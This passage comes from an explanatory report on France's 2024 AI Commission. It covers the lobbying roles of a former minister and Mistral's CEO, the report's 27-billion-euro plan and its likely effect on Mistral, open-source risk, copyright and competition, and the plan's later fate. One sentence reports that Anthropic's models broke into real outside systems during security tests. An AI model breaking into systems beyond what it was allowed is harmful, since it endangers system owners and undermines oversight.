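O testified under oath on 13 May 2026. Latombe opened the hearing with a summary of O's role at Mistral but asked nothing about the HATVP. Chatelain asked the remaining questions and later took over the chair. When she suggested that people speak differently for the state and for a company, O answered that his positions had not changed "d'un iota" (by one iota) and offered to send her quotations.

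At a conference in New York in 2022, O said "we need more regulation", according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and accepted that Europe's rules might have to differ from America's. A year later he was warning that European rules would damage competitiveness. His explanation is that he supports rules on risky uses and large platforms but opposes rules on the technology itself, and he told the deputies that the first version of the AI Act had been well balanced. There is some support for this explanation, since he regretted that the EU was delaying the duties on high-risk AI, including AI for children, even though his new company sells AI products for education and would have to comply with them.

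Other parts of his account were less accurate. O said the provisions he objected to had appeared in September 2023. The threshold based on computing power did emerge that autumn, but the Parliament had voted for duties on foundation models in June, and O had started his open letter against the Act that month. He also said developers must request authorisation for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, whereas the Act requires them to notify the European Commission and manage the risks. He told the Assemblée nationale that such rules were no problem for a company with as much money as Mistral but would burden smaller ones. Mensch had argued much the same the day before.

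### What applies to Mensch

Mensch had never been a minister, so the rules on former ministers don't apply to him. He had no former government colleagues he was barred from lobbying, no confidential ministry papers, and no HATVP conditions to follow. He also hadn't defended the public side of the argument before joining the private side. These circumstances made O's case a scandal, and critics who attribute them to Mensch because the two men worked together are mistaken.

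Mensch also had a commercial interest, and it was probably larger than O's. O advised Mistral and owned about one percent of it, while Mensch ran the company and was responsible for its whole strategy, including the lobbying and the negotiations with Microsoft. Morin-Desailly's question to Barrot applies almost as well to Mensch without the words "former minister": how could someone from a company defending its own interests sit on a committee meant to inform public policy? Barrot could point to the HATVP when she asked about O, but he would have needed another answer for Mensch, because the authority's checks on former ministers did not cover him.

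## What did the report recommend, and did it favour Mistral?

The Commission asked the government to spend about 5 billion euros a year on AI for five years, and several of its 25 recommendations would have helped a company like Mistral. But most of the money was for things that Mistral neither makes nor directly needs, and the Commission backed copyright rules that could cost the company money. It did not ask for changes to the AI Act's duties on foundation models, which Mistral had lobbied against.

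### The plan and its cost

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission put the cost of its plan at 27 billion euros over five years, or 0.3 percent of public spending. The state had been spending far less. According to *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a review by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, the government committed just under 1.3 billion euros to the first phase of its AI strategy, from 2018 to 2022, and budgeted about 1.1 billion for the second, from 2023 to 2025. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because the Commission's plan included computer chips, which had a separate national strategy. But even across France 2030, the state's general investment programme, commitments to AI had reached only 3.4 billion euros by the end of 2024.

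The table lists the main proposals with the Commission's own cost estimates. The last column is a judgement about a company in Mistral's position in early 2024.

| Proposal | Public money over five years | Likely effect on Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| European chips designed for AI | €7.7bn | Little for years |
| AI in public services | €5.5bn | Gain, as a possible supplier |
| Investment in digital companies, including the "France & AI" fund | €3.6bn | Gain |
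| AI in healthcare | €3bn | Little |
| Use of AI across the economy | €2.6bn | Gain, as a possible supplier |
| Training, at university and at work | €1.4bn | Small gain |
| Public research | €1bn | Small gain |
| Computing power | €1bn | Gain |
| AI in schools | €1bn | Small gain |
| Global governance, including a world AI organisation | €300m | Possible cost |
| Platform for cultural data | €35m | Mixed |
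| Personal data and reform of the CNIL | €16m | Small gain |
| Evaluation of AI systems | €15m | Mixed |
| Support for open-source models | None | Gain |
| Copyright transparency | None | Cost |
| Competition rules | None | Mostly a gain |

### Money, computing power and customers

The "France & AI" fund was to hold 10 billion euros, 3 billion from the state and 7 billion from companies. The Commission suggested that the 250 largest French-controlled companies contribute about 25 million each, raising a little over 6 billion. It aimed the fund at start-ups in applied AI and at smaller firms that wanted to modernise, so a foundation-model developer like Mistral was not the most obvious recipient. But in the same chapter, the Commission complained that European funds rarely invest more than 30 million euros at a time, while some companies need hundreds of millions or even billions. Mistral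 was among the French AI companies that most needed investments of that size.

The benefit is easier to see with computing power. The Commission wanted France to secure at least 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, from private suppliers in 2024. The number follows from its assumptions about who would use them:

- five companies training new foundation models, with 2,000 chips each
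- 50 companies adapting such models, with 200 each
- 1,000 companies using them in their business, with ten each

Each group accounts for 10,000 chips, so a third of the capacity was for just five companies. The Commission counted only two French companies in a Stanford ranking of the most accurate foundation models, so Mistral would have shared that third with very few others. The target was still modest, since Meta alone planned to buy 300,000 such chips that year.

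The Commission also proposed a tax credit for research projects that rent computing power, provided the data centre was in France. American cloud companies could qualify by building data centres there. Mistral would have benefited when it rented computing power in France.

The recommendations might have helped Mistral most by bringing it customers. The Commission wanted the state to buy early from small, innovative companies, and it proposed 2.6 billion euros to spread AI through the economy while "promoting the use of European solutions". But it did not want France to wait for European tools, so American suppliers could have won much of the new business. Mistral would have had a bigger market and a political argument in its favour, but no share of that market would have been reserved for it.

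### Open-source models

In its chapter on open-source models, the Commission concluded that open foundation models "do not pose any significant additional risk compared with closed models" and recommended supporting them internationally. This chapter needs the most careful reading because its conclusion suited Meta and Mistral, and three Commission members had ties to them.

On biological weapons, the report relied on a study by the research organisation RAND and said that a model seemed to help no more than a search engine. It accepted that open models make disinformation and non-consensual images cheaper or easier to produce, and cited a 70 percent fall in the cost of producing disinformation. But it said that restricting new models would not reduce the risk, because models that could do this were already widely available.

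This argument is reasonable for abilities that published models already have, but poor for more capable, unreleased models, because a company can't recall a model's parameters once people have downloaded them. The Commission expected AI to improve quickly, so it should have addressed those models.

The chapter did not favour Mistral in every respect, though. The Commission described Meta's and Mistral's models as only partially open. It said that outsiders need to know a model's training methods and data, as well as its parameters, to inspect or modify it properly. Mistral did not disclose its training data. The recommendation also included no funding, and the Commission wanted public support to go to components that no private company had an interest in producing, such as adaptations of models to rare languages.

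### Copyright and competition

European copyright law lets developers copy protected works to train AI if they obtained them lawfully and the owner hasn't opted out. Owners complained that they couldn't use the opt-out without knowing what developers had copied. The AI Commission agreed, and wanted developers to disclose that they had used protected works and to name a contact for the owners. It also proposed a platform where the two sides could find each other and agree on licences and payment. It wrote that developers had demonstrably trained generative models on databases containing pirated works.

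For Mistral this meant paperwork, possible legal claims and perhaps payment for text it could otherwise use for free. The Commission softened the proposal by asking for the simplest possible procedure and letting developers give details privately where confidentiality required it. The platform would also have offered Mistral good French-language material, which was scarce in most models' training data. Even so, a commission serving the developers among its members would be very unlikely to have written this chapter. Its most likely advocate was Alexandra Bensamoun, the copyright scholar.

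On competition, the Commission mostly sided with newcomers. It wanted the EU to supplement the Digital Markets Act, its law on dominant online platforms, so that regulators could also act against dominance elsewhere in AI, such as chips and cloud computing. Mistral would have gained from cheaper and more varied suppliers.

In the same chapter, the Commission warned that funding from the technology giants could give them a form of control over AI start-ups, even without formal ownership. It cited OpenAI's link to Microsoft and Anthropic's links to Amazon and Google as examples, but left out Mistral's February deal with Microsoft. The omission may have been innocent, since the passage was about American companies, Mistral's deal was much smaller, and the text may have been nearly finished. But readers in March 2024 would still have wanted to know that one of the signatories ran a company with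 a similar arrangement.

### The smaller effects

The most expensive proposal, 7.7 billion euros for European chips, would have done little for Mistral in the near future because a chip industry takes years to build. Easier access to health data would also have made little difference to a developer of general language models. The Commission noted that generative AI needs cultural data more than personal data. It also proposed broader changes to the CNIL that any French AI company would have welcomed: faster replies, a mandate that included innovation, and a board with a wider range of skills.

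In public research, the Commission wanted at least to double funding and to try out an "AI exception" that would free researchers from paperwork. It also recommended allowing salaries above 80,000 euros a year without special arrangements and making it easier for researchers to work part-time for companies. Mistral could have hired from a larger pool, although universities would also have become slightly better at keeping people. Universities would still have struggled to compete, since the Commission noted that private salaries were commonly ten times higher.

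The proposed World AI Organization would have set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them, which could have meant extra costs for Mistral. Companies would have had a formal role in running it, alongside governments, researchers and others. The Commission also proposed a separate international fund of 500 million euros a year for public-interest AI, partly "to prevent potential conflicts of interest" between setting standards and handing out money. The Commission was evidently aware of the risk of such conflicts, but it published no comparable precaution for its own members.

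### The AI Act

Negotiators had already agreed the AI Act when the Commission reported, and the Commission treated it as settled. Most of its advice concerned how France should apply the law. The Commission warned that "cumbersome manual documentation" could make compliance a burden for small companies, and it wanted developers to be able to automate much of the work. That would have helped Mistral and every other small developer.

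The Commission also preferred several specialised regulators to a single French authority. This mattered to companies selling AI for medicine or recruitment, but much less to Mistral, because the European AI Office in Brussels supervises general-purpose models. The Commission leaned towards stricter rules on two points. It supported broader labelling of AI-generated content than the Act required, and it said regulators should keep checking whether the duty to disclose training data ought to cover specialised models too.

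The report came closest to Mistral's lobbying in a footnote about the United States. President Biden's executive order used the amount of computation used to train a model to decide who had to report to the government, and the Commission called such thresholds a poor measure of what a model can do. The AI Act has the same kind of threshold. The criticism was a fair technical point, but the Commission based no proposal on it. Elsewhere, the report praised France's position in the AI Act negotiations for trying to reconcile protection with innovation. Mistral would have agreed with both passages, but neither could change the Act, which was about to pass.

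### Did the proposals come from Mensch?

The main proposals that suited Mistral had an obvious source other than Mensch. Philippe Aghion had raised the spending gap with the United States and China at the launch, before Mensch had attended a plenary session. The finished report made the same case with figures. Venture capital funds invested 2.8 billion dollars in French AI in 2022, against 56.8 billion in the United States. After adjusting for the size of the two economies, the Commission calculated that France needed to invest at least three times as much. It estimated that AI could double annual growth for a time and add 250 to 420 billion euros to GDP after ten years. These forecasts are open to dispute, but an economist who accepted them would recommend a large fund whether or not Mistral existed.

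How the money was divided doesn't suggest a plan written for Mistral either. Investment in companies and computing power together made up about 17 percent of the total, while chips and public services made up nearly half. The report based its estimate of how many chips a developer needs on figures Meta had published for its Llama 2 model, so outsiders could check it without relying on Mensch's word.

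Mensch's influence over the wording is harder to rule out. The open-source chapter is the most plausible place for it, because its conclusion suited Mistral and its reasoning had a gap. But Yann LeCun's employer had the same interest in that conclusion, and many academic researchers agreed with it.

### Objections to the treatment of risk

In its counter-report, Pause IA accused the Commission of ignoring AI safety research, playing down the risks to cybersecurity and jobs, and confusing two open letters. The last charge is correct. The Commission described a declaration from spring 2023 that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That was a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety in May, but the Commission's footnote cites "Pause Giant AI Experiments", a March letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked for a six-month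 halt in training the most powerful systems.

The mistake doesn't affect any recommendation. But it appears in the main passage on the most serious risk, and neither the members nor their rapporteurs caught it, which suggests they hadn't given the subject much attention.

The charge about safety research is partly right. The Commission said that no existing AI posed an existential threat and that such hypothetical risks shouldn't determine the whole approach to AI. It also called for vigilance and said it was "essential" for France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems. It discussed red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and methods for making a model forget part of its training data. But it allotted only 15 million euros to evaluation, about one euro in every 1,800 of the plan, and its proposal to double public research funding reserved nothing for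 safety. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, also criticised the report.

The Commission acknowledged that criminals were already using generative AI to produce convincing forgeries. It saw no sign that AI would give criminals a permanent advantage in cybersecurity, provided that defenders used it too. This looked too optimistic by 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, although defenders were also using AI to find and fix serious flaws.

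The Commission was more open about jobs than the charge implies. It said that AI would eliminate some jobs and transform many others, that the national effect on employment would probably be favourable, and that AI was an "existential challenge" for many artists and translators. The spending it proposed was less convincing, at 5 million euros to study the effects on employment and 200 million to retrain people already at work. UGICT-CGT, which is the CGT union's branch for engineers, managers and technicians and a rival of Franca Salis-Madinier's CFDT, also criticised the report.

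The Commission also cited a survey in which 68 percent of French respondents wanted a pause in AI development. It compared their concerns to early fears of trains and electricity, and didn't discuss whether a pause might be justified. Mistral had no interest in a pause, but neither did Google or Meta. The government had set up the Commission to help France move faster, and that assignment probably influenced the response more than any single member did.

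### What became of the plan

The Commission wanted a new national strategy by mid-2024. President Macron announced the next phase in February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. Until then the government continued with the second phase, which dated from 2021. The Cour des comptes found that the state had budgeted a third less for this phase than it first announced, and had paid out only 289 million euros by the end of June 2025.

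The government did add generative AI to that phase as a priority. The auditors attributed the change to the breakthrough of large language models and to France's almost complete dependence on foreign technology at the time. Both reasons were apparent without the Commission's work. The priority received 136 million euros, which included funding for an extension of the public supercomputer Jean Zay. Support for companies adopting AI received 10 million euros, whereas the Commission had proposed 2.6 billion over five years for spreading AI through the economy.

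Even a modest idea for public research moved slowly. In May 2024, two months after the Commission reported, the government announced 40 million euros for research chairs, on condition that institutions created permanent posts. A year later it had committed none of the money, and it postponed the scheme to the third phase.

In November 2025 the Cour des comptes said policy had not adequately covered five areas: training, adoption by companies, data, chips and related infrastructure, and the use of AI in government. The Commission had assigned more than 60 percent of its 27 billion euros to these areas. The auditors now asked for a "realistic" ambition on chips. Earlier advice had also been only partly followed. The auditors judged that about a third of the recommendations in Cédric Villani's 2018 report still largely awaited action.

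Some of the Commission's proposals reappeared in 2025 in a different form. Bpifrance announced that it would invest up to 10 billion euros in AI by 2029. The fund the Commission proposed had the same total, but 7 billion of it was to come from large companies. The government set up Inesia, a national institute for evaluating AI systems, which coordinates existing public bodies and so fits the Commission's preference for shared expertise over a single authority. At the Paris summit, governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI, a public-interest partnership with an initial 400 million dollars that resembled the Commission's proposed international fund, but no World AI Organization was created.

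Mensch had no visible part in this later work, but two other members did. Anne Bouverot prepared the summit as Macron's special envoy, and Martin Tisné led the creation of Current AI. The report therefore had some influence on French policy, especially abroad, but the state did not carry out the spending plan as written. Mistral grew quickly in the same period, mainly through private investment and sales, so even the proposals that suited it best can explain only a small part of its success.
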